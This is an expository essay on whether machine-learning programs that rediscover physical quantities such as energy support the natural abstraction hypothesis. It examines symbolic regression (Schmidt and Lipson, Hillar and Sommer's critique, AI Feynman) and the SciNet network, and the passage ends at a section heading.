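# Machine learning recovery of physical macrovariables as a test of convergent abstraction

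## Macrovariables, built-in assumptions and what a rediscovery could show

Physicists describe large systems with a small number of quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, the magnetization of a magnet, or the energy and angular momentum of a planet in orbit. Since 2009, researchers have run learning programs on measured or simulated data from such systems and reported that the programs arrive at the same quantities. These reports bear on the old philosophical question of whether quantities such as energy are features of the world or of how people describe it. If learners that share nothing except the world arrive at energy, it is hard to dismiss energy as a human habit of description. The agreement is much weaker evidence when the experimenters had already built energy into the inputs, the training goal or the design of the program.

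### A gas and a pendulum

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete classical description, the *microstate*, lists three coordinates and three velocity components for each molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. But the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature are enough to calculate how hard the air pushes on a piston. A *macrovariable* is a quantity of this kind, computed from many details of a system and sufficient for some class of predictions about it. The class of predictions is part of the definition, because temperature doesn't help predict where a particular molecule will be a second from now.

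A pendulum is easier to calculate with. It too consists of an enormous number of atoms, but two macrovariables are enough to predict its swing, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. These are its *state variables*, a set of numbers that fixes a system's future given its laws. Take a bob of 1 kg on a light rod of 1 m, without friction, where gravity is 9.8 m/s². Its energy in joules is

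E = 9.8 (1 − cos θ) + ½ ω².

When the bob is released at rest from 60°, E is 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9. At 30° its angular speed is 2.68 radians per second, the first term is 1.31 and the second is 3.59. At the bottom its angular speed is 3.13 radians per second, the first term is zero and the second is 4.9. E stays the same as the angle and velocity change, which makes it a *conserved quantity*, a function of a system's state that stays constant along each trajectory.

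Other variables can describe the same swing. Let u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω, with θ in radians. At release u and v are both 1.05, and at the bottom, where the bob is moving in the negative direction, they are −3.13 and 3.13. Neither u nor v is an angle or a velocity, but θ is half of u + v and ω is half of u − v, so the new pair predicts the future exactly as well as the old one. An invertible change of variables like this, which keeps the information but changes how it is written, is called a *reparametrization*. Energy can be rewritten too, since E² and 2E + 3 are constant along the swing if E is. Shalizi and Moore note in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume pick out the same macroscopic states as temperature and entropy. A program that returns u and v from pendulum data has therefore found the right information in an unfamiliar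 form. If it returns θ and ω, it has also recovered the familiar form, and something in the data or the program must explain why.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), starts from the information about a system that is still relevant "far away" from it, after noise has wiped out nearly all the rest. A gear contains a vast number of vibrating atoms, but its angle of rotation is the only number needed to predict the gearbox. Wentworth also proposes a mechanism for balls that bounce elastically in a box. Chaos amplifies the slightest uncertainty about their positions and velocities until only the conserved quantities are predictable: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. These are variables of the ideal gas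 law, and the argument explains why conserved quantities and macrovariables so often turn up together.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that low-dimensional summaries like these exist for physical systems and that many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth says in his slides that something like the first half, the existence of such summaries, has to be true pretty often for science to work the way it does. He is interested in the hypothesis because people could specify what they want from AI systems much more easily if those systems form the same concepts as people.

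Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* means that for most systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures what matters far away. *Human-compatibility* means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and *convergence* means that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same ones. A result can support one claim without supporting the others. For example, if ten networks train on films of a pendulum and each needs exactly two internal numbers to predict the next frame, that supports abstractability. But if the two numbers turn out to be mixtures like u and v, they match human concepts poorly, and if every network has its own mixture, the networks encode the same information in different variables.

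Wentworth proposed testing convergence by training a predictor on a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter knows, then looking for those abstractions in what the predictor has learned. Many of the physics experiments have this form, though several predate his proposal.

Calling two learners' abstractions the "same" involves a further claim, which *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates with the gear. One learner could track the gear's rotational velocity and its temperature, while another could track only a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights gives a continuous family of variables, each of which keeps slightly different information. None of these sums is a reparametrization of the original pair, since the two values can't be recovered from one number. For abstractions to be natural in Wentworth's sense, the variables that learners actually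 use must form a roughly discrete set that includes velocity and temperature but excludes the arbitrary sums.

Even perfect agreement among learners would not show whether an abstraction is a feature of the world or of learners under similar pressures. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post that defends a weaker rival to Wentworth's claim, compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which have very different ancestors but similar bodies because both had to move fast through water. On this view, learners also converge when they face similar pressures in similar environments. One reader of the post replied that these pressures are close to universal, because any learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. This is a good reply, but it removes the doubt about energy only if predicting well within those limits is all that the successful programs had in common, which has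 to be checked for each experiment.

The two positions differ over *observer-independence*. A variable is observer-independent if learners would single it out whatever their sensors, goals and architecture.

### Why physics, and what physics lets in

Physics suits such tests because physicists already know the answers. For a frictionless pendulum, they know the number of state variables, which quantity is conserved and the formula for it. There are no comparably definite answers for concepts like "tree" or "chair". Physical simulations are also easy to run, and an experimenter can add friction, hide a variable or change the force law and check whether the learner's output changes to match.

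The same knowledge can leak into the experiment through simulated data. To simulate a pendulum, a programmer writes equations in θ and ω, and the computer returns a column of numbers for each. A program trained on those columns does not have to find the state variables, because they are its input. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) introduced a network called SciNet in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* and raised a similar worry, that a network trained on simulated data might merely rediscover the theory that generated the data. They answered that experiments could have produced the same data, and that a network might still find a conceptually different theory with the same predictions. The first answer is fair for the well-tested physics they used, but the second does not help much when the network returns the textbook variables, as they reported it did.

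Knowing the answer also influences how researchers design the learner. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World*, a 2019 review, remarks that techniques of this kind incorporate physical intuition, so they test how well a network learns more than whether it can produce a theory from scratch.

### Three tools and their priors

An *autoencoder* is a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder f turns an input x, say a photograph of 10,000 pixels, into a few numbers f(x), and the decoder g rebuilds the photograph from those numbers alone. Training adjusts both to make the error ‖x − g(f(x))‖² small on average. The numbers in the narrow layer between the encoder and decoder are called *latent variables*. One latent variable is enough for photographs of a single pendulum swinging against a fixed background, because the pendulum's angle determines every pixel. With no latent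 variables, the decoder can only produce an average picture. An experimenter can therefore count variables by widening the layer until the error stops falling.

Identifying the variables is harder. If h is any invertible function, then the encoder h∘f with the decoder g∘h⁻¹ makes the same error as f with g. The error therefore gives no reason to choose θ over θ³, or the pair θ and ω over the pair u and v. That choice has to come from an *inductive bias*, or *prior*, which is anything in a learner, other than the data, that makes it prefer some solutions to others. Every learner has one, and there are theorems on what data can and cannot determine without it.

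*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula as well as the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a formula that somebody has already chosen. Given samples of x₁, …, xₙ and y, symbolic regression looks for an expression f with y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), built from a stock of operations such as addition, multiplication, sine and exponential. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, describe a common method that imitates evolution. Over many generations, the program mutates and recombines a population of formulas and discards the least fit. The stock of operations is already a prior, because choosing it well can require knowing something about the system beforehand. For the vibrations of a membrane, Wetzel and colleagues note that the stock should include Bessel functions, which describe the modes in which the membrane vibrates.

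A *linear probe* tests whether an experimenter can read a known quantity from a trained network's internal activations. The experimenter records the activations, finds the weighted sum of them (plus a constant) that best fits the quantity, and reports R², the share of the quantity's variance that the fit explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the pendulum example, if a network's activations are u and v, a probe recovers ω perfectly, with weights ½ and −½, but fails to recover E, even though u and v together determine E completely. It fails because reversing the signs of both θ and ω leaves E unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum of u and v. Over data that are symmetric under this reversal, the best linear fit therefore has an R² of zero.

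### What would count as evidence

Suppose a program trains on pendulum data and its output is the energy. This supports the observer-independence of energy only to the degree that the program would have failed had energy not been special in the data. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write S for the hypothesis that the regularities in the data single out the variable, and R for the event that the program recovers it. Observing R multiplies the odds on S by

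P(R | S) / P(R | not S).

In a hypothetical example, the program would recover energy in 90 runs out of 100 if energy is special and in 5 if it is not. A recovery then multiplies the odds that energy is special by 18. If the experimenter's choices raise the second figure from 5 to 80, the same recovery raises the odds by only one eighth. A close match to the textbook formula strengthens the evidence only if such a match would be unlikely when energy is not special.

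In real cases, the result usually depends on both built-in assumptions and data. For example, a program might search for an expression of the form A(1 − cos θ) + Bω² that stays constant along each swing, with A and B not both zero. For the pendulum above, it would return A/B = 19.6, and the expression would be the energy up to a constant factor. The programmer chose the cosine, the square and the requirement of constancy, but the ratio came from the data. Whether any solution existed also depended on the data, because with friction no choice of A and B would have worked. The result is therefore evidence that this pendulum conserves something of that form, but hardly evidence that a learner without the programmer's hint would have looked for a conserved quantity.

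Experimenters cannot observe P(R | not S) directly, but they can gather some evidence about it. They can remove the suspected assumption and train again, or give the same program data in which the variable has lost its role, such as swings with friction. If the variable disappears when the assumption is removed, the assumption was at least partly responsible for the rediscovery. If the variable still appears after changes of sensors, goal and architecture, the evidence that it is observer-independent is much stronger than any single run could provide.

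### Where assumptions enter

Assumptions can enter such an experiment through the measured variables and sampled situations, the training objective, the architecture, the readout, and the experimenter's selection of successful runs. SciNet is a convenient example because its designers were open about their choices. Its encoder compresses observations into a few latent variables. Its decoder receives only those variables and a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time, and must produce the answer.

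The choice of measurements limits which macrovariables a network can recover. A single photograph does not show velocity, so a network trained on single photographs of pendulums cannot find ω. Shalizi and Moore build this dependence into their definition of a macrostate. An observer starts with the variables that they can measure and that interest them. If the present values of those variables predict the future less well than their whole history does, the observer adds variables until the history no longer improves the prediction. Once the observer has chosen a starting set, the dynamics determine the single coarsest description at which this process ends.

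*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) denies that even the ideal gas has a unique set of macroscopic variables. It argues that counting microstates requires dividing a continuous space of positions and velocities into cells, and that the physics does not dictate how. The argument has some force for entropy, although making all the cells uniformly smaller only shifts the entropy by a constant. It has little force for total energy or the number of molecules, which are defined without cells.

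The learned variables also depend on which situations the experimenter samples. Iten and colleagues make their result conditional on the physical parameters varying independently in the training data. SciNet stored a damped pendulum's frequency and damping factor in separate latent variables. If every fast pendulum in the data had also been heavily damped, a single number would have been enough for both.

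The training objective determines what is worth storing. SciNet's latent variables need only hold what is necessary to answer the questions, so a network that only has to report a pendulum's frequency can discard its current angle. Iten and colleagues also reward latent variables for being statistically independent, and they stress that the designer chooses the criterion for a good representation, which is not a property of the physical system. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* therefore overstates SciNet's independence when it describes it as a network without constraints or previous knowledge.

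A network's architecture can influence the result even more. In one of the SciNet experiments, the network received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict later ones. Its designers allowed its latent variables to change only by adding a constant at each time step. The network stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The simulation assumed circular orbits, on which those angles grow by a constant amount every week, so the restriction did much to determine the answer. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a parallel from image recognition. Standard classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs but make serious errors after tiny deliberate alterations. The agreement becomes much more robust if the designers make the network classify each picture consistently at several resolutions.

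Somebody then has to interpret what the trained network has learned. Wetzel and colleagues point out that checking for an expected concept is usually easy, while finding a new one without any initial idea is very difficult. Iten and colleagues accordingly compare the latent variables with a parametrization they already have in mind. Such a comparison could miss an equally good variable that no physicist has thought of. A researcher could also credit the network with a variable it never computed, because a sufficiently flexible fit will compute E from θ and ω by itself. Numerical scores do not remove the difficulty. When researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, re-examined the claim that large AI models converge on a shared picture of the world, they kept returning to the question of what the similarity scores meant, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view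 of the world?* (2026).

Selection of runs is the hardest of the five for outsiders to detect. If a network has a 5% chance of producing something that resembles the energy by accident, an experimenter who trains twenty networks has a 64% chance of seeing this at least once. Researchers can also select results unintentionally. *An Ontology of Representations* observes that researchers who compare vision networks more readily notice and report units that respond to edges and curves, which look alike across networks, than a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Iten and colleagues state that SciNet worked on every example they tested and that they did not choose the examples based on whether it had worked.

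## Symbolic regression on pendulum data and the dispute over its fitness function

Programs that search data for physical laws predate the experiments of 2009. Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON in the late 1970s, and *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (Hills and colleagues, 2015) lists the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law among its rediscoveries. BACON used a few rules of thumb. If two columns of numbers rose together, it formed their ratio; if one rose while the other fell, it formed their product; and it stopped when a column was constant. For example, the distances D of Earth, Mars and Jupiter from the Sun are 1, 1.52 and 5.20 times Earth's distance, and their periods P are 1, 1.88 and 11.9 years. Both columns rise, so the program tries D/P, which is 1, 0.81 and 0.44. D/P falls while D rises, so it tries their product, D²/P, which is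 1, 1.23 and 2.28. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is 1.00 for all three planets, as Kepler's third law predicts.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that most of the discovery lay in choosing the data for the table. They argued that Kepler would hardly have needed thirteen years if he had been given only a list of mean distances and periods. The objection applies equally to the gas law, because Langley had chosen pressure, volume and temperature as the variables before BACON found how they are related.

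### Schmidt and Lipson's experiment

For *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recorded the motion of real devices from undergraduate physics courses: a car held between two springs on an air track, two cars joined by three springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion is chaotic at high energy. Because the data were measured, they had no simulator's equations built into them, but people still prepared the variables. According to *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), cameras tracked infrared markers in three dimensions. For the double pendulum, the researchers projected the markers onto the plane of the swing and calculated the angle of each arm. They smoothed the recordings to obtain velocities. The program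 was therefore given the angles θ and angular velocities ω and did not have to find them.

The evolutionary search began with random formulas made of the measured variables, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. A population of 2,048 formulas evolved on 32 processor cores. In one lineage that Schmidt and Lipson printed, a search for the equation of an ellipse started from x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, and reached y² + cx² after thirteen mutations and recombinations. They estimated that there are roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible formulas with up to 128 operations, not counting different values of the constants.

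The difficulty was deciding which formulas should score well. A conserved quantity stays constant, but so does sin²θ + cos²θ for any data, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) is nearly constant. In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2010) describe how their simpler attempts failed. When they rewarded formulas for being zero on all the data, the evolutionary search produced x − x almost immediately. They added a check that simplified each formula and rejected any that reduced to zero, but the search then produced formulas that were always zero but too complicated for the check to catch. Rewarding formulas for being nonzero away from the data led to expressions like 1/(1 + x²), which are close to zero over most of the data. None of these methods found the equation of a circle in twenty one-hour trials.

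The score that worked compares rates of change. Suppose f(x, y) keeps its value while x and y vary. Over a short time, the change in f that comes from x must cancel the change that comes from y:

(∂f/∂x) Δx + (∂f/∂y) Δy = 0, and therefore Δx/Δy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x).

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x while y stays fixed. The left side of the second equation comes from the data and the right side from the candidate formula. The program takes the absolute difference d between the two sides at each of the N data points, then averages −log(1 + d) over all the points to get the score. A perfect formula scores zero, and any mismatch lowers the score.

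When the one-metre pendulum released from 60° passes 30° on the way down, θ is changing at −2.68 radians per second and ω at −4.9 per second, so the data give Δθ/Δω = 0.55. For the energy E, ∂E/∂ω is ω, or −2.68, and ∂E/∂θ is 9.8 sin θ, or 4.9, so the formula also gives 0.55. The wrong guess θ² + ω² gives 5.1. The near-constant 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) gives zero because it does not contain ω, and sin²θ + cos²θ gives zero divided by zero. The test excludes the trivial constants, but any function of the energy also passes.

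### What the program found

For the pendulum, the program returned ω² − 19.6 cos θ, which is twice the energy of the one-metre pendulum less a constant. For the double pendulum it returned

k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄ cos θ₁ − k₅ cos θ₂,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the upper and lower arm and the k's are numbers. This has the form of the total energy. Schmidt and Lipson then fitted the formula to 100 simulated double pendulums with different masses and lengths, and a further search found how the k's depend on them. The only absolute constant left over was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity.

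The search took a few minutes for the single car and 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum. Seeding the double pendulum search with terms from the simpler systems cut its time to 7 or 8 hours. Each run ended with a list of about ten formulas of different lengths, and a person picked the final one. Accuracy usually jumped at one length and then hardly improved, so Schmidt and Lipson's rule was to pick the formula at the jump. In all their experiments, that formula was an exact law of physics.

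Schmidt and Lipson concluded that the algorithm had found these laws "[w]ithout any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Their own results are good evidence against so broad a claim, because the type of law the program found changed with its inputs. Given only positions, it found that the pendulum moves on a circle. It found energy laws when velocities were added, and Newton's second law when accelerations were included. Schmidt and Lipson themselves say that the choice of variables biases the search towards one type of law. So whether the program found energy laws or some other true statement about the pendulum depended partly on which variables a person had supplied.

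The program's results also depended on which motions were sampled. It settled on the conservation of angular momentum when given only chaotic, high-energy swings of the double pendulum. This law is simpler than the energy law and approximately true when the arms move so fast that gravity has little effect. The program settled on small-angle approximations when given only slow swings with both arms in step. It found the exact energy law when the researchers combined the two kinds of data.

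Changing the available operations had a milder effect. Without cosine, the program wrote the cosine as a shifted sine. Without sine or cosine, it returned ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴, which is close to the expansion of the energy in powers of θ. Of the variations, this result is the most favorable to the view that energy is a property of the pendulum, because the program still found approximately the same quantity without the function used in the textbook formula.

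### Hillar and Sommer's proof

The score described so far works for two variables, and the double pendulum has four. For larger systems, Schmidt and Lipson's supplement replaces the partial derivatives with "symbolic derivatives", which allow for one variable changing together with another. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that this replacement makes the score useless. If x and y are the variables that change together, the definitions are

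δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy),

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx),

where dx/dy is the ratio measured in the data. The formula's prediction for this ratio is δf/δy divided by δf/δx. Now multiply δf/δx by dx/dy. Because (dy/dx)(dx/dy) = 1, the result is

(∂f/∂x)(dx/dy) + ∂f/∂y,

which is δf/δy. The quotient is therefore dx/dy for every f, wherever the division is possible.

Suppose the data give dx/dy = 2 at the point x = 3, y = 4. For f = xy, the symbolic derivatives with respect to y and x are 3 + 4 × 2 = 11 and 4 + 3 × ½ = 5.5, and their quotient is 2. For f = x + 5y, the derivatives are 7 and 3.5, and the quotient is also 2. The measured dx/dy is already used to calculate the prediction, so the error is zero and all formulas tie for the best score.

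In a worked example in their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson put the energy of the double pendulum into these definitions, with θ₁ and θ₂ as the two variables, and simplified the quotient until it equalled the measured ratio. They took the agreement as confirmation, but Hillar and Sommer's proof implies that any other function would have agreed too. Hillar and Sommer also calculated the published score on Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of an oscillator and found that it was flat across a family of formulas that included the energy. A score they built from the equations of mechanics peaked at the energy.

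### What a working score must have assumed

A flat score cannot guide a search, yet the program did find the energy among an astronomical number of formulas. It must have used some other score. Hillar and Sommer conjectured that it used ordinary partial derivatives after all, and rewarded formulas for which

(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x) ± (dx/dt)/(dy/dt)

is close to zero for some pair of variables, with either sign allowed. The supplement supports them on the sign. Schmidt and Lipson write there that they changed signs in the score "to vary the types of law equations we search for".

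Let x be a position and y its velocity, so that dx/dt = y. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

y (∂f/∂x) + (dy/dt)(∂f/∂y) = 0.

For these devices, the *Hamiltonian* H is the total energy, kinetic plus potential. For a unit mass, it obeys Hamilton's equations, ∂H/∂x = −dy/dt and ∂H/∂y = y. Substituting these into the left side gives −y(dy/dt) + (dy/dt)y, which is zero. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the score had laws of physics built into it and that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false.

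For the plus sign, this goes too far. The left side of the condition is the rate at which f changes along the trajectory, so the condition requires only that f be constant there. Hamilton's equations imply that energy meets it, but so does the conserved quantity in the standard predator-prey model, which involves no forces. Schmidt and Lipson built in the assumption that a nontrivial constant is worth looking for. That assumption came from physics and is a large hint, but it does not specify what the constant is.

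The criticism is much stronger for the minus sign. The *Lagrangian* L is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and physicists derive equations of motion from it. It is not conserved. In the pendulum example it is −4.9 joules at release and 4.9 at the bottom. Substituting L = ½my² − V(x), where m is the mass and V the potential energy, into the condition with the minus sign gives m(dy/dt) = −dV/dx, Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential. It is hard to think of a reason to flip the sign that does not come from mechanics. The sign may even have been flipped without anyone noticing. The supplement's formula for a search without cosine is ω² − 19.6 sin(θ − 1.57). Since sin(θ − π/2) = −cos θ, this has the signs of the Lagrangian, not the energy, unless the minus is a misprint.

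The flipped test finds a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy is a plain sum of terms like ½mv². In a double pendulum, the lower arm hangs from the upper one, so the kinetic energy also contains ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on the angles as well as the velocities. The true Lagrangian therefore fails the test. Hillar and Sommer suggest that this is why Schmidt and Lipson found the double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian. Schmidt and Lipson's main paper, however, reports Hamiltonian and Lagrangian equations for every system, and a caption in the supplement labels a single formula as both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian of the double pendulum, although the two differ in the sign of the gravity terms.

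Hillar and Sommer's account of the success also has a gap. For example, a double pendulum might have 1 m arms and 1 kg bobs, with the upper arm horizontal, the lower arm hanging straight down, and both turning at 1 radian per second. If f is the total energy, the left side of the plus-sign condition is −2 joules per second for the upper arm's angle and velocity and +2 for the lower arm's. These sum to zero, as they must, but a program that tested one arm at a time would reject the correct formula.

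A different reading of the supplement avoids both the gap and the flat score. Hillar and Sommer's proof applies when the two variables in the tested ratio are also the two that change together, as in the worked example. But the supplement treats the choice of dependent variables separately and allows two dependent pairs in a system of four variables. Suppose θ₁ is paired with θ₂ and ω₁ with ω₂, and the program tests the ratio of θ₁ to ω₁. If A is the rate of change in f due to the changing angular velocities, and B the rate due to the changing angles, the quotient of symbolic derivatives is (dθ₁/dω₁)(A/B). With the sign reversed, it matches the data exactly when A = −B, meaning that f is constant. The double pendulum's energy passes this test. To match without the sign reversal, its Lagrangian would need A = B, and it fails because the kinetic energy depends on the angles. On this reading,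 the published formula is badly explained and its worked example tests nothing, but the method is a legitimate search for constants.

*Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had circulated a four-page version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, in 2009. The online bibliography of genetic programming lists this version and mentions a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. In their *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*, Schmidt and Lipson repeated their claim that the system had worked without any prior knowledge of physics, geometry or kinematics.

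Hillar and Sommer had recommended putting the equations of mechanics into the score openly, and Hills and colleagues did so. Their program searches for a Lagrangian that satisfies the principle of least action, from which the equations of motion follow. They described this as embedding a general physical principle and very little else. On simulated data from a Duffing oscillator (a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches), the program recovered the textbook Lagrangian with coefficients correct to the sixth decimal place. For the pendulum, it could use only polynomials and returned an expression that the researchers could not easily relate to the usual one. This expression predicted swings of the size in the training data but failed for other sizes. Training on several sizes of swing widened the range it could predict, and a version with sines and cosines found the textbook formula,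 though only after the researchers had biased the search. Even with the physics built in, whether the program found the familiar form of the law depended on the range of the data and the available functions.

### AI Feynman

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark also relied on physical assumptions, which they stated explicitly. Their program AI Feynman (2020) takes a table of data and looks for a formula that gives one column, such as a force, in terms of the others. They tested it on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and reported that it found all of them, while Eureqa, the commercial version of Schmidt and Lipson's software, found 71.

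Physical units narrow the search at the start. If the target is the period of a pendulum in seconds, and the other columns are length, mass and the acceleration due to gravity, only the square root of length over gravitational acceleration has units of seconds. Mass drops out because no other column contains kilograms. The program next looks for symmetries. Testing directly whether a function f(x₁, x₂) depends only on x₁ − x₂ would require points with exactly the same difference, which real data almost never contain. So the program trains a neural network to approximate f, adds the same amount to both inputs, and checks whether the output stays the same. If it does, the program replaces the two variables with their difference. It also tests whether the function is separable, meaning a sum or product of parts that share no variables. If so, it can solve each part alone. The remaining formula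 is usually short, and the program tries low-order polynomials and a few elementary functions first.

In *AI theorist?*, a commentary on the program, the physicist Ilya Nemenman (2020) regarded the explicit search for symmetries as its best idea. He doubted that it needed neural networks, since ordinary linear regression on small differences could detect the same symmetries. He also pointed out that, to recover Newton's law of gravitation, the program needed the correct units of the gravitational constant and about a million data points. Newton had to introduce the constant himself and used far fewer data points. Relative noise of one part in 10,000 often made the program fail, and few experiments are that precise. Nemenman's hardest question was which assumptions to use where physicists have no intuition. Data from living things may have a simple structure without having the symmetries of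 physics or the form of a low-order polynomial.

AI Feynman bears less directly than Schmidt and Lipson's program on whether macrovariables are features of the world, because it is given the quantity of interest as a column of data and only has to relate it to the other columns. Schmidt and Lipson's program had to find a quantity that was not in its data. AI Feynman's units also supply a good deal of physics. Knowing that a joule is a kilogram metre squared per second squared is enough to derive the formula for kinetic energy from mass and speed, apart from the factor of one half.

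### Symbolic regression in 2025 and 2026

Evolutionary search is still widely used, with better ways of keeping the population varied. PySR, an open-source library by Miles Cranmer, evolves several partly separate populations so that a mediocre formula cannot take over early. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) keeps formulas that differ in features such as length or number of variables, and adds constraints from physics. SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, does not use evolution. The user writes a library of candidate terms, and a regression fits the data with as few of them as possible. Other researchers have combined symbolic regression with neural networks, in one case to extract the law of gravitation from solar system data.

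Trivial formulas remain a problem when the table has no target column. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* by pre-training a model on other problems before applying it to the data in question. Pre-training can help a program identify meaningful equations, but it is also a prior that is harder to inspect than a list of permitted operations.

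All these methods normally start from variables that a person has chosen, so the objection to BACON still applies to them. AI-Newton (2025), by Fang and colleagues, partly addresses it. They gave their program noisy data from 46 simulated mechanics experiments, including coordinates, times, geometric information and experimental settings, but not mass, force or energy. The program proposed its own concepts and tested whether they made the laws simpler and more general. It arrived at Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. However, the designers had still decided what counts as a plausible concept and how concepts may combine, and the simulator ran on Newtonian mechanics.

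Success on known laws has become harder to interpret since researchers began using large language models to propose formulas. When an evolutionary program does well on equations from Feynman's lectures, the credit goes to the search and to designers who chose operations that suit textbook physics. A language model, however, was very probably trained on those equations. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench (2025) because they suspected that models were reproducing memorized equations. Some of its 239 problems put familiar laws into unfamiliar mathematical forms, and others add invented terms to known equations. The best system they tested, using language models available in early 2025, reached a symbolic accuracy of 31.5%. Newer models may do much better, but memorization remains a concern. A model that returns ½ω² − 9.8 cos θ for pendulum data may have learned the formula from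 physicists, and in that case its agreement with them is no evidence that the data single out energy.

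## SciNet and the smallest set of parameters that answers a question

Symbolic regression starts from variables that a person has chosen. Raban Iten, Tony Metger and three colleagues at ETH Zürich designed SciNet, a neural network, to learn its own variables instead. They described this as progress towards discovery "without making prior assumptions about the system", and tested SciNet on four simulated systems.

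### The loss and its penalty

Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer a. For each latent variable, the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives μ plus random noise of size σ. From these noisy latents and the question, the decoder computes its own answer â. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

(â − a)² + (β/2) Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ²),

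where the sum runs over the latents and β sets the weight of the second term. That term measures how far the distribution of each noisy latent is from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation gives the decoder only noise and has the lowest possible penalty. To transmit a value accurately, the encoder must make σ small, which makes −log σ² large. If a latent's values, noise included, have a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.1, the sum is on average 4.6 above its minimum, and half of that, 2.3, is multiplied by β. The decoder could reach the same accuracy by averaging two noisier latents that carry the same value, each with σ = 0.14. But their combined penalty would be 3.9 instead of 2.3, so storing a value twice raises the loss without improving the answers.

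Iten and colleagues also show that the average penalty is at least as large as the statistical dependence among the latents, so a penalty near zero would guarantee nearly independent latents. But a network that stores anything useful has a substantial penalty, so this bound doesn't guarantee that its latents are nearly independent.

The experiments differed in how many latents the designers provided and how heavily they weighted the penalty.

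| Experiment | Latents provided | β | Content after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 3 | 0.001 | spring constant, damping factor, nothing | below 2% of the amplitude |
| Collision | 1 | 0 | total angular momentum | below 4% of the rod's length |
| Quantum states | 0–5 for one qubit, 0–9 for two | 0.0001 | not identified | levels off at about 2 and 6 latents |
| Sun and Mars | 2 | 0.001–0.1 | mixtures of two angles seen from the Sun | below 0.4% of a full circle |

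### The pendulum in numbers

The simulated pendulum is a 1 kg mass on which a spring of strength κ pulls while friction of strength b slows it down. Its position in metres after t seconds is

x(t) = e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt), with ω = √(κ − b²/4).

Across examples, κ varied from 5 to 10 kg/s² and b from 0.5 to 1 kg/s. The mass, amplitude and phase were fixed. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds, and the question was a time between 0 and 10 seconds.

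With κ = 5 and b = 0.5, the mass is at 0.44 m after three seconds. Raising κ to 10 puts it at −0.47 m, while raising b to 1 instead puts it at 0.22 m. A decoder without information about κ would have to predict the same position in the first two cases, so it would be wrong by at least 0.45 m in one of them. The network therefore needs both parameters. Nothing else in the formula varies, so a third latent could only repeat what the other two contain. With σ = 0.1, this would add 0.001 × 2.3 = 0.0023 to the loss. The squared prediction error was already below 0.02² = 0.0004, so even perfect predictions would have reduced the loss by less than the third latent added. In the trained network, the third latent stayed almost constant.

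The count of two depends on what the experimenters varied. If they had also varied the amplitude, the network would have needed a third latent. If they had varied the mass, two latents would still have been enough, but they would have had to encode κ/m and b/m, because positions alone do not determine the mass. It is also somewhat unclear whether one of the latents stores the frequency or the spring constant. Iten and colleagues call it the frequency in their main text and the spring constant in their plots. Over the sampled range, ω is almost a linear function of κ and changes by only about 2% with b, so a latent that looks linear in either ω or κ looks nearly linear in the other.

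### Why the two parameters separated

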